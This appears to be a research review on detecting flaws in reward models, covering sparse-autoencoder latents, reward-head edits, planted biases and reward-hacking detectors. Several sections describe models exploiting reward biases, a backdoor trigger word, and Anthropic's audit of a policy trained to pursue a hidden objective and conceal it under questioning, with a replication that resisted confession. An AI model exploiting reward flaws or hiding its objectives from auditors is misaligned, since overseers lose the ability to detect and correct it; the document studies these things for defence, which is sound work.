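A reward model is usually a language model with a different last step. The language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, an activation, for every token. Normally the last step turns the final activation into probabilities for the next token. In a reward model, a reward head turns it into a single score:

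R(x, y) = w · h + b

Here h is the final activation of the last token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant.

The individual numbers in an activation are usually hard to interpret, because each tends to contribute to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the activation as a combination of a few latents out of a very large set. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use this version:

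z = TopK( E(h − c) )

ĥ = Dz + c

The autoencoder learns the matrices E and D and the constants c from data. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, which gives z, the latents' values. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared error of the reconstruction ĥ. Because only K latents are active at once, each has to stand for something that recurs across many texts. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhang and colleagues use 65,536 latents to represent 4,096 numbers, with 192 latents active at a time.

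Each latent adds its own direction d, a column of D, to the activation in proportion to the latent's value. To work out what a latent stands for, researchers read the passages where it is most active or have a language model describe them.

If the autoencoder reads the final activation, a latent's contribution to the reward is its value times w · d. For example, a latent with a value of 3 and a w · d of 0.2 would add 0.6 points. Nadaf (2026) describes this decomposition in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, but had not yet run it.

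### Estimating each latent's effect

This shortcut doesn't work at earlier layers, because the remaining layers transform the activation in complicated ways. The direct test is ablation, which means setting one latent to zero, running the rest of the model and recording how much the reward changes. Ablating each of a layer's 32,000 latents on each of thousands of responses takes far too many runs.

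Attribution patching estimates the effect of every latent at once. It uses the gradient, the same calculation that training uses to adjust a network, to find how steeply the reward changes with each latent:

change in R when latent i is off ≈ −zᵢ · ∂R/∂zᵢ

If a latent has a value of 3 and the reward rises by 0.4 for each unit, switching the latent off should lower the reward by about 1.2.

The estimate is exact only if the slope stays the same as the latent falls to zero. Suppose the reward rises by 2 points as a latent goes from 0 to 1, then levels off. At a value of 3 the slope is zero, so attribution patching would estimate no effect, although switching the latent off would lower the reward by 2 points. Integrated gradients refines the method by averaging the slope at several points between the latent's current value and zero. At values of 3, 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75 the slopes are 0, 0, 0 and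 2, which average 0.5. Multiplying that by 3 gives an estimated loss of 1.5 points, much closer to the true 2.

Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann used four such steps in 2024 to pick out the 300 latents with the largest estimated effects from the 32,000 in a layer. They then switched off only those 300, one at a time, which cut the number of ablations by a factor of about 100. This shortcut misses latents whose effects the estimate badly understates. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) cites a recent paper that examines when attribution patching errs and proposes a second-order correction.

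### Five patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model

Riggs and Brinkmann studied an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters, which they call a preference model. It was trained on Anthropic's public dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 latents on each of six layers (2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20). The layer 20 autoencoder reconstructed activations poorly.

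To find the important latents, Riggs and Brinkmann used the 2,000 pairs of responses, out of roughly 155,000, with the largest difference in reward between the preferred and the rejected response. This made the search practical, but they acknowledge that it would miss many latents that matter elsewhere in the data. These pairs may also have been a poor place to look for flaws. If they were chosen because the preferred response had a much higher reward, as the description suggests, the reward model strongly agreed with people on them. Pairs on which it strongly disagreed with people seem more likely to reveal flaws.

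For each important latent, they read the responses whose reward changed most when they switched the latent off. One latent was active on "I don't know". Switching it off raised the reward for one preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02, but didn't change the reward for the rejected response because the latent was not active there. To check their interpretation, they then wrote short test responses and switched off the relevant latents to see whether the difference in reward disappeared.

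| Pattern | Effect on the reward | Test responses | Result of switching off the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lower | It scored −7.19, below an irrelevant fact about Paris and a joke | The reward rose, but not enough to explain the difference |
| Repeating earlier text | Lower | Exact repeats scored worse than other answers to five questions | The gap narrowed but did not close, even with several more latents off |
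| Web addresses | Lower | Invented addresses scored below an unrelated fact about Paris | The gap remained with the top five latents off |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Higher | Adding it to a correct answer about France's capital raised the reward | With four latents off, the bonus disappeared in only two of the edited versions |
| Conceding that the user is right | Higher | "You're right" and "I stand corrected" raised the reward on several factual questions | With three latents off, the reward fell, but not all the way |

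The edits provide fairly direct evidence that these patterns affect the score. But the latents fully accounted for the effect in only two versions of one test. One possible reason is that an autoencoder often splits one concept among several latents. The reward model's response to web addresses, for example, involved separate latents for the characters after "https", the slash after ".com" and other parts. Some of the effect may also depend on information that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

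Alternatively, the test responses may have differed in some other way. Riggs and Brinkmann noticed that punctuation raised the reward, so a bare "I don't know" without a full stop would score lower for that reason too. If so, the edit overstates the effect of the phrase, whereas missing latents would mean the ablation understates it. The results don't show how much each explanation contributed.

Some latents also remained unexplained. Several were active on the names of films and famous people, and Riggs could not write test responses that changed the reward as expected.

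### Are these patterns flaws?

Riggs and Brinkmann did not measure whether people or another model disliked the features, so their work has no equivalent of J(A). Conceding to a user who is wrong is plainly bad. A penalty for web addresses is harder to judge, because an invented address deserves a low score but a useful one does not. "I don't know" is sometimes the best answer, though a reward model should discourage it when the question is easy.

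The tests also used only responses under 100 tokens long, and none covered several rounds of conversation. Riggs believed, without having checked, that the assistant in the training data never thanked itself and then replied "No problem!" If so, a policy is unlikely to discover the bonus for doing this. Agreeing with the user is much more common in ordinary responses, so a policy could easily learn to do more of it.

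The reward model was poor, as Riggs admitted. On its own training data, it scored preferred responses only 1.36 points higher than rejected ones on average. Riggs expected a commercial model of the time to have fewer such crude flaws. The results are therefore better evidence about the method than about current reward models.

### Would reading the examples have been enough?

One reader objected that the work lacked the obvious baseline, which needs no autoencoder. A person could look at high-scoring responses, notice that they are longer or contain "thank you" more often, and edit a few responses to check whether those features affect the score. According to this reader, people at AI companies already do this and have found strong spurious features such as length.

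The five patterns support the objection, because all of them are short phrases or visible features of the text that someone reading the same 2,000 pairs might well have noticed. Another reader counted some of the phrases in the training conversations and thought the counts, especially those for web addresses, made it easy to see where the reward model got its preferences. The same counts also showed many conversations in which the preference pointed the wrong way.

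When asked about the baseline, Riggs had low expectations of using the method to find spurious features across a large dataset without a hypothesis, at least with that implementation, which had missed some of the latents relevant to the reward. Riggs thought that more computing power, autoencoders on more layers, more data and better filtering would improve the results.

The reply made a stronger case for using latents when one response scores much higher than another for no apparent reason. A researcher can list the latents whose effects on the reward differ between the two responses, which suggests explanations and a way to test each one. Riggs thought this could work better than reading alone, but had not compared the two methods.

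A fair comparison would give both approaches the same pairs and the same amount of a researcher's time, then count the biases that survive tests on new prompts. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who looked for undesirable latents that raise the reward. They describe their initial attempts as "not as fruitful" as their evolutionary search, which needed only text and scores, but they still think searching for latents is viable. They don't say how hard they tried, so this is weak evidence against sparse autoencoders.

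Descriptions of latents also depend on the text that researchers use to interpret them. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues had this problem in earlier experiments, in which they trained small language models by reinforcement learning to write positive film reviews. GPT-4's descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films for 21 of 50 latents after the training, but also for 13 of 50 before it. The researchers thought it unlikely that so many of the original model's latents were about films. They had shown GPT-4 only film reviews, so it could not distinguish a latent for negative opinions from one for negative opinions about films. There are similar doubts about autoencoders on text embeddings, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports difficulty reproducing the features that Movva and colleagues had reported.

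### SARM: a reward model built from latents

Riggs and Brinkmann had to estimate each latent's effect because their autoencoder read a middle layer of an existing model. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by designing a new kind of reward model, SARM, in which the effect is explicit. They train an autoencoder on the middle layer of a language model, throw away all the later layers and compute the reward directly from the latents:

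R(x, y) = Σ zᵢwᵢ

Each latent i has one weight wᵢ, which SARM learns from ordinary preference data. Sorting the latents by weight therefore shows which ones add to the reward. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the ordinary reward models in the comparison, so the design did not make the model less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues did not use this to find unknown flaws, though it looks like a good starting point. They had GPT-4o describe the latents and presented examples with sensible weights, such as a positive weight for a latent about calculations and programming and a negative weight for one about harmful advice.

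The published passages hint at what a search might find. GPT-4o described one positively weighted latent as "ethical considerations". The latent activates on a warning against asking for sensitive information by email and a suggestion to discuss equality and respect, but also on a stock closing line that invites further questions. If it is as active on that line as on the others, SARM may be giving extra reward for a pleasantry. Another latent, which has a negative weight and is described as relating to offensive content, activates on a fairly harmless joke about three men in a bar. A few counterfactual pairs would be enough to test these possibilities, but nobody has reported doing so.

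Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing a weight has the expected effect. They chose a latent linked to safety and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards for the preferred answers to safety questions rose, while the other rewards hardly changed. This shows that a developer can adjust a concept once someone has located it, but SARM did not discover any flaws.

### SAFER and the latents it discards

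Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, ranked latents by how differently they respond to preferred and rejected answers. They trained small reward models on about 102,000 comparisons, mostly about harmful requests, and an autoencoder with 16,384 latents. Each latent's score is

sᵢ = (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) / (aᵢ⁺ + aᵢ⁻ + C)

where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are its total activity on preferred and rejected responses, and C is the average of aᵢ⁺ + aᵢ⁻ over all latents. With C at 20, a latent with totals of 30 and 10 scores 0.33. One with totals of 1 and 0 scores only 0.05, so C prevents latents that are hardly ever active from topping the list.

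This score requires no hypothesis about what the latents mean, but the next step removes most of its value for finding unknown flaws. GPT-4o rated the top latents from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 that received a 5. They describe this step as filtering out spurious patterns that are unrelated to safety but still distinguish preferred from rejected responses. Someone looking for unknown biases would want to read the latents that this step discards.

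The score also measures a difference between two sets of responses, not how a latent affects the reward, and the descriptions can be misleading. The top latent, with a score of 0.59, was more active on the preferred responses, which are supposed to be the safe ones. But GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The latent may respond to any discussion of such material, including a refusal.

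As a group, the 32 latents track safety. Shi and colleagues used them to score how strongly each comparison trained the reward model to favour safe behaviour, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some of the highest-scoring comparisons, and retrained the model. Swapping 5% of the data this way lowered the smaller model's accuracy on safety questions from 92.3% to 71.8%, but did not lower its accuracy on general chat. Swapping a random 5% had almost no effect on safety. The latents were less useful for improving the data. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest safety scores raised accuracy to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% after removing a random 4%.

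SAFER therefore found a concept that its developers chose in advance. It could probably also find flaws if someone read the latents that GPT-4o rated irrelevant.

### Detecting changes that flip a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zürich, looks for latents that are active when a reward model makes a particular kind of mistake. The researchers started with pairs that the reward model ranked correctly and changed them until it preferred the worse response, using three methods:

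- GPT-4o paraphrased the words to which the reward was most sensitive.
- The researchers added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, such as a sentence calling it helpful and safe.
- For a model that someone had deliberately corrupted during training, they added the trigger word "SUDO" to the prompt.

They then trained a classifier on the raw activations or the latents to distinguish altered pairs from the originals. They also tried two repairs. One suppresses the latents that the alterations activate most, and the other learns a correction to the reward from all the latents. The table shows results on Anthropic's harmlessness data, with Skywork-V2-8B in the first two rows and the corrupted model in the last.

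| Alteration | Detected from raw activations | Detected from latents | Correct after suppressing latents | Correct after learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 50.9% | 94.6% | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Added warning and endorsement | 68.9% | 93.9% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Trigger word | 54.3% | 92.7% | 95.1% | 21.3% |

Detection from latents was far better, but the classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing in the paraphrased pairs, rather than anything specific to a flipped preference. Paraphrases that did not change the preference would have been a better comparison group than untouched text.

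The repairs worked less well than detection. The reward model got every altered pair wrong before the repairs, so choosing at random would have corrected half of them. With either repair, Skywork-V2-8B still got well under half of the paraphrased pairs right. Suppressing latents also lowered its RewardBench 2 score from 87.0% to about 81%, while the learned correction left the score almost unchanged.

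The researchers specified all three alterations before looking inside the model, and the classifier needs examples of an alteration to learn from. The study therefore measures known weaknesses and partly removes them. The higher reward for a self-endorsement is a real bias, but the researchers thought of testing for it themselves rather than discovering it from the latents.

### HARVE: editing the reward head

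Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, remove flaws without an autoencoder. They take pairs in which one response is good and the other contains a specified fault, such as a fake legal authority or a missing caveat, and keep those where the reward model prefers the faulty response. For each type of fault, they average the change in the final activation from the good response to the faulty one. Scaled to length 1, this average is a direction v. They then edit the reward head:

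w_new = w − α(w · v)v

With several types of fault, the edit applies to all their directions together. The constant α sets its strength.

Suppose each activation has just two numbers, the original head is w = (3, 4), and the direction v is (1, 0). If a faulty response's activation differs from a good one's by (2, −1), the original head scores the faulty response 2 points higher, since 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2. With α at 1, the new head is (0, 4), which ignores the first number and scores the faulty response 4 points lower than the good one.

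Liu and colleagues chose an α between 1.1 and 2.5 for each of eight reward models. An α above 1 reverses a preference rather than only removing it, so the edited head penalises any text that moves the activation in the direction of the faulty responses, including harmless text.

The edit raised the share of pairs ranked correctly by 15 to 36 percentage points on the types of fault it targeted, depending on the reward model. Fine-tuning on the same examples helped less in every case. On other types of fault, the edit raised the share for five models and lowered it by up to two points for three. (The paper's text reports an improvement for all eight, but its results table does not.) Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against an edited model. This is an important gap because Lamparth and colleagues found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a penalty meant to correct length bias made a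 policy overconfident instead.

HARVE needs examples of a fault before it can remove it, so it can't be used to find unknown faults. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, did reveal several failures, including a reward model that scored the properly qualified answer higher than one without its caveats only 21% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also split each direction into a part shared with general style, such as elaboration and confident wording, and a remainder specific to the fault. Removing the style part lowered the share ranked correctly by 0.8 points on average, removing the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. If this holds more generally, a flaw may depend on a combination of features, none of which looks important on its own, so a search that examines one latent at a time could miss it.

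Other recent repairs also target biases that researchers have already named. *SteerRM* (2026) uses pairs written in different formats to find the latents that respond to formatting, then suppresses them. Fein and colleagues train linear probes (simple classifiers that read activations) on labelled examples of a bias, and use the probes to reduce the simpler biases.

### What internals add to tests on text

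The main advantage of ablation, or switching off a latent, is that the text stays the same. With no rewriter involved, there is no risk of accidentally correcting a typo or improving the tone. If the reward falls, something the latent represents was raising it.

A latent's description comes from reading examples, so it can be wrong in the same way as a person's explanation of high-scoring responses. Ablating the latent may also produce activations that no real text would. In a counterfactual pair, both versions are real text and readers can inspect the edit, but other things may have changed along with the intended feature. Ablation and counterfactual pairs are therefore much better evidence when they agree than either is alone.

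Measuring how much a component contributes to a reward model's score gives weaker evidence than intervening on the component. Nadaf calculated how much each of 64 components adds directly to the final score, then swapped each component's activations between a preferred and a rejected response and measured how far the score moved. In two reward models, the rankings of components by these two measures had average correlations of −0.26 and −0.03, so the components that contributed most directly were not the ones that mattered most when swapped. Nadaf used only one pair of responses for each of three qualities, and swapping an early layer replaces much of the information about the text, so large effects there are expected. Nadaf also tested only direct contributions, so the result does not show that attribution patching fails, because that method estimates effects through all the later layers.

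Nadaf's other experiments show how easily an internal measurement can mislead. In a Skywork model, adding a direction for "agreement", confidence or hedging to the activation raised the reward by similar amounts. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so the directions probably share something more general, such as fluency, and the agreement result doesn't show that the model prefers sycophancy. When Nadaf tested the same model on text, it strongly penalised the sycophantic versions, although there were only two pairs.

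Latents may be most useful for checking whether a rewrite changed only the feature being tested. In Riggs's example, shortening a response to test for length bias might also remove its final punctuation. A researcher who knows which latents affect the reward can compare their values before and after the edit. If the latent for final punctuation changed along with those for length, the pair doesn't isolate the effect of length, and the researcher can redo the rewrite. Using several rewriters, or a second rewrite that reverses the first, doesn't reveal this problem, because both methods use only the text and its score. Comparing latents can still miss changes that the autoencoder doesn't represent, and the unexplained gaps in Riggs and Brinkmann's tests suggest that these could be substantial.

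This use requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to AI companies' private reward models. Nadaf estimates that training an autoencoder on one layer takes 8 to 24 hours on a single high-end GPU. The ETH Zürich researchers have already trained autoencoders on Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model in which Wang and colleagues found their ten biases. Running the pairs for those biases through these autoencoders could show whether the model rewards the suggestion of a mental health professional itself or the longer, more helpful answer around it.

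## Tests in which the flaw was planted

Nobody has a full list of the flaws in a real reward model, so nobody can say what share of them a search has found. The evolutionary search of Wang and colleagues produced candidate biases in seven of its 20 topics. The other 13 may contain no biases, or the search may have missed them. Similarly, Ravuru and Srivastava's search found no patterns in the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, which they say could mean either that the data contain no surface pattern or that their lines of code could not express one.

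Planting a flaw removes this uncertainty. A researcher gives a reward model a preference of known size, runs the search, and checks whether the search finds that preference.

### Three planted features

Wang and colleagues tested their search with three features that a simple text-matching rule can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists. One ordinary reward model served as both the target and the judge. Whenever a response had the planted feature, they added a bonus b to the target's score and subtracted b from the judge's. With b = 1, a response that would normally score 3 got 4 from the target and 2 from the judge. They also added random noise to both scores to represent the other features that affect a reward.

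They then ran only the first step of the search, in which a language model lists features that might explain the rewards. A trial succeeded if the planted feature was on the list.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues planted a preference for affirmative openings and kept the bonus fixed while increasing the noise. The language model still proposed relevant features when the signal was very weak. They conclude that this step does not only propose features that separate high scores from low ones. If some answers open with "Sure!" and others don't, a language model may mention the difference whatever the scores are. The experiment therefore mostly measures whether the language model can pick out a feature in the text, rather than how sensitive it is to the reward. A run with no bonus would show how much the reward contributes. The extra proposals do no harm in the full search, because later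 steps drop the irrelevant features.

The other experiment varied how common the feature was by combining the three features with different prompt topics. Detection was best when a fair share of the responses had the feature and a fair share lacked it. It fell towards both extremes because, when nearly every answer contains a list or hardly any does, there are few examples of one kind to compare with the other.

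With ten trials per condition, the rates are very uncertain. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. The features were also familiar ones that any language model can name, so the test probably overstates recall. But it left out mutation, the step that led to triple spacing, so the full search may do better on rare features. Wang and colleagues conclude that they have probably not missed any "obvious and pervasive" biases, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

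### An exploit in one response in a thousand

Suppose an exploit appears in one of every 1,000 ordinary responses, and the language model reads 500 responses. The chance that none of them contains the exploit is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The model would have to read about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once. Even then, one example may not be enough to identify the exploit, because that response will differ from the others in dozens of other ways.

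A policy in training generates far more text than the search examines. Over 1,000 steps with 500 responses each, an exploit found in 0.1% of responses would appear about 500 times and earn a higher reward each time. Under the formula for the ideal policy with β at 0.1, a feature worth one point would rise from 0.1% of responses to 96%, while one worth 0.4 points would rise only to about 5%. An exploit can therefore be too rare for the search to find but common enough for a policy to learn.

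The full search does sometimes reach rare features. Four of the ten biases that Wang and colleagues confirmed involve features found in fewer than 2% of ordinary responses: triple spacing (0.0%), the checklist for reporting unethical behaviour (0.0%), the opening claim to be objective (0.4%) and the unsourced quotation (1.6%). The language model must have guessed these features or reached them by mutation. Nobody has measured how often this works, because the planted test covered only the first step.

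Filtering the responses by reward score first may be a remedy that takes less compute, since scoring a response requires much less than having a large language model study it. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses contain the exploit, scores follow a normal distribution, and the exploit adds two standard deviations to a response's score. Keeping only scores more than three standard deviations above the average leaves about 135 responses without the exploit and 16 with it. This raises the exploit's share from 0.1% to about 11%, which is enough for a reader to notice a pattern. If the exploit adds only half a standard deviation, its share rises to just 0.5%, so filtering helps mainly with strong exploits. A planted test could check this by giving a rare feature bonuses of different sizes.

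### Fictional biases taught to a policy

The most elaborate test with planted biases was an audit of a policy rather than a reward model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) invented 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring chocolate in recipes even where it doesn't belong, preferring a naming style that Python programmers avoid, and penalising advice to see a doctor.

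The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents that described the biases as the findings of an Oxford study. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52, using example responses and reinforcement learning with a simulated reward. The documents also covered the other five, but the later training never rewarded them. The model still began to exploit those five more often. It also exploited new biases that it read about in a news article in the prompt. A model trained without the documents did this far less. The researchers conclude that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believes reward models favour. They also trained it to hide this objective when questioned.

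Four teams that did not know about this then investigated the model. Their main task was to explain why it ended poems with lines about the poem itself, one of the five unrewarded biases, and to list related behaviours. To succeed, a team had to trace the behaviour to the model's beliefs about reward models and identify more than 90% of the biases.

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Hours of work, all members |
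|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A latent from a sparse autoencoder | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Latents, after cataloguing odd behaviour | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled replies, then keyword searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Team 1's single researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which latents were active on it. One of these latents was also active on the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the 4.5 million text sequences in the main dataset. Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's reply, as if the model were making private notes about what not to mention, and let the model continue. The model mentioned reward models or RLHF in 11% of the continuations.

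Team 1's success is weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than it seems, because the researchers later found one of the invented documents without them. They entered the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which compares the meanings of texts without using the audited model, and the document came up as the 20th result. The latents were more useful when the search started from an example of the behaviour. A relevant latent was active when the model added gold's atomic number to an answer about wedding rings, whereas semantic searches with such examples usually failed.

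All three successful teams got their list of biases from the invented documents, or from a model that had read them. A developer looking for an unknown flaw in a real reward model has no such documents. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may have made the task unrealistically easy. There was also no trained reward model to examine, because the reward was simulated.

Team 4's result may therefore be more relevant to unknown flaws. The team identified less than 15% of the behaviours, or at most seven of the 52. This is the closest available estimate of recall for people who can only talk to a policy. Many of the biases show up only in a particular setting, such as a recipe or a piece of code, so an investigator has to happen to make the right kind of request.

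### The replication on Llama 3.3 70B

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation. Before they trained the model to resist questioning, an automated interrogator could get it to confess. Afterwards the model almost never confessed, even when the interrogator knew the secret or could write the start of the model's replies.

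Two other techniques from the original study also stopped working, with rates close to zero on the replication. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation had revealed the biases in 1.2% of samples from Anthropic's model, and having it complete a third-person text about "the assistant" had revealed them in 11.4%. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes training a separate "honest persona" to report on a model, used the replication as a test case. Without that persona, the same audit questions produced no admissions.

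One latent looked more promising because it was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging the user to vote, and also on the documents about the biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used an existing sparse autoencoder, trained on the original Llama and not on the invented documents, and found this latent among the 20 most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

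In the original Llama, however, the same latent responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. Someone who didn't already know the answer could easily have labelled it "technical content" and moved on. The researchers ran no blind audit and say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped in one. Here too, the model they examined was the policy.

### Biases planted in the reward itself

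Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in the reward and then compared ways of detecting the result. Their reward comes from a language model that grades responses against a written rubric, not from a trained reward model of the usual kind. A second language model checks for one planted feature, and the policy receives

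reward = clean score + α · b

where b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. They set α to 0.5 in the main experiments. Because they record the clean score separately, they can see when the policy starts to gain reward without getting better.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two datasets with four planted preferences, one per run. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of the preferred feature appearing in successful responses divided by its odds in unsuccessful ones, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses.

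| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| | A specific output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| | Phrases of blessing | – | Never |
| Health questions | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| | A specific output format | – | Never |

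As a search method, ordinary training found six of the eight planted biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that it missed the other two because the features were too rare in those settings, and that a longer run might have found them. In the six successful runs, the policy generally exploited a feature sooner if it was correlated with good answers, probably because training reinforced both together. Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage on the health questions. It lowered the policy's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 before training to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4.

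How hard a feature was to produce also mattered. When simply asked to produce each feature, the policy managed the output format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Once the policy had begun to exploit the format, the format also spread more slowly than the other features, and the size of the bonus had almost no effect on how fast it spread.

The detectors were given the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards from each run and had to identify when hacking began. The most accurate was an agent that compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what has changed and narrows down the starting point. Its errors totaled 120 steps over the six runs. General-purpose coding agents were off by 198 to 420 steps in total, and monitors that read each step separately raised no alarm in three of the runs. These figures measure timing, not whether a detector correctly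 named the planted preference. All six runs contained hacking, so the figures don't show how often the detectors would raise false alarms in runs without it.

Two other tests planted a flaw, but neither searched a reward model for an unknown one. The classifier in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* learned to detect a planted trigger word from examples that contained it, so someone had to know the trigger already. *ToxScreen* (2026) compares four methods of recovering an unknown trigger from language models. Three of them use the model's gradients to optimise a prompt. These never recovered the trigger, but they found other strings that also broke the model's safeguards. The fourth ranks candidate strings by how often they cause the bad behaviour, and it recovered the trigger wherever the trigger worked well.

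The gradient methods would get a recall of zero in that test even though they found real weaknesses. The same could happen with an attacker such as Adv-RM. If someone planted a preference for a certain phrase, the attacker might find that gibberish scores even higher and never use the phrase. A fair test would also have to count unplanted flaws, after confirming them separately.

No published study appears to compare a trained attacker, an evolutionary search and a search through latents on the same reward model with the same hidden set of planted flaws, though this would be the most useful comparison. Claims that one of these methods finds more flaws than another therefore rest on different reward models and different definitions of success.

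### When the bias is in the policy's writing

A reward model can pass a test for a planted bias and still reward that bias in practice. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". They then tested four reward models that had no part in that training, using 1,000 pairs of responses with similar content, one with the word and one without. All four usually preferred the response without it. Yet when the same models scored the policy's own responses, those with the word had a higher average score.

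| Reward model | Pairs in which it preferred "AI" | Average score of the policy's responses with "AI" | Average without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

The pair test correctly showed that the reward models do not favor the word. They gave responses containing it higher scores because those responses were better. But choosing responses by reward would still make the word more common. A search that relies only on counterfactual pairs would correctly find no bias but miss this change. Comparing plain averages would reveal the problem but suggest the wrong model as its cause.

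### How closely planted flaws resemble natural ones

When a separate rule adds a bonus to the score, the reward model's weights and activations do not change. Wang and colleagues planted their three features this way, and Wang, Hao and colleagues did much the same with their second judge. Such tests suit methods that use only text and scores, but they cannot test a search through latents, because no latent inside the model causes the preference.

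The bonus is also much simpler than a natural bias, because it has the same size on every prompt and depends on a feature that someone could describe in advance. Triple spacing, by contrast, raised the reward on some topics and lowered it on others. The gibberish that TOMPA found has no known description, so nobody could have planted it. Recall is therefore likely to be higher on simple planted features than on the flaws that are hardest to think of.

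*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that a researcher cannot plant an opportunity to invent a reference, because any model that has to support a claim can do so at any time. Detecting invented references is also harder than looking for a fixed phrase, since someone has to check whether each source exists.

Flaws planted by training leave traces inside the model, but they can also leave artificial clues. In the Anthropic audit, Team 3 found the invented documents partly because the language model that wrote them kept reusing the same fictional names. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of facts implanted with such documents, found that asking a model about its surprising beliefs could help to expose the implanted facts. The method of planting also affects how hard a flaw is to find. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 language models with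 hidden behaviours and found that those trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. A natural flaw in a reward model comes from preference data, and learning from preferences is closer to learning from demonstrations than from documents, so the success of the three Anthropic teams may be a poor guide to how easily natural flaws can be found.

Planting a flaw can change more than the intended behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check both whether the altered model shows the planted behaviour and whether it keeps its general abilities. According to its review of earlier work, the Anthropic study reported only the check for the planted behaviour.

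For reward models, the most natural method may be to plant the flaw in the comparisons. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues planted a preference for lists this way, and the preference became part of the network itself. A researcher who uses this method no longer sets the flaw's size directly and has to measure R(A) after training, on each topic separately. The altered comparisons may also teach the model something else that the preferred responses had in common, so the record of planted flaws could be incomplete.

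## Flaws noticed during training runs and after release

Real training runs and released products show which flaws ordinary training exploits, because a policy has already learned the exploit and someone has noticed it. Tests with planted flaws measure how well a search works, but they don't provide this evidence. Developers can get similar evidence by deliberately over-optimising to look for flaws, but in most of the cases below they were trying to train a better model.

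### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI took roughly four months and several model versions to find out why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check those words too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time, and it thinks the habit may have begun earlier.

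Someone had to suggest the two words as a hypothesis before they could be counted. Ranking every word by its change in frequency would have avoided this, but the frequencies of rare words fluctuate a lot, so "goblin" might have been lost among names from the news.

A small error in the reward can cause a 175% increase, which means 2.75 times as many mentions. If β is 0.1 (an illustrative value, not OpenAI's setting), the formula for the ideal policy implies that a reward gap of about 0.1 points is enough. A test on rewritten responses could easily miss a gap this small, since the margin of error in Wang and colleagues' test of invented details was about five times as large.

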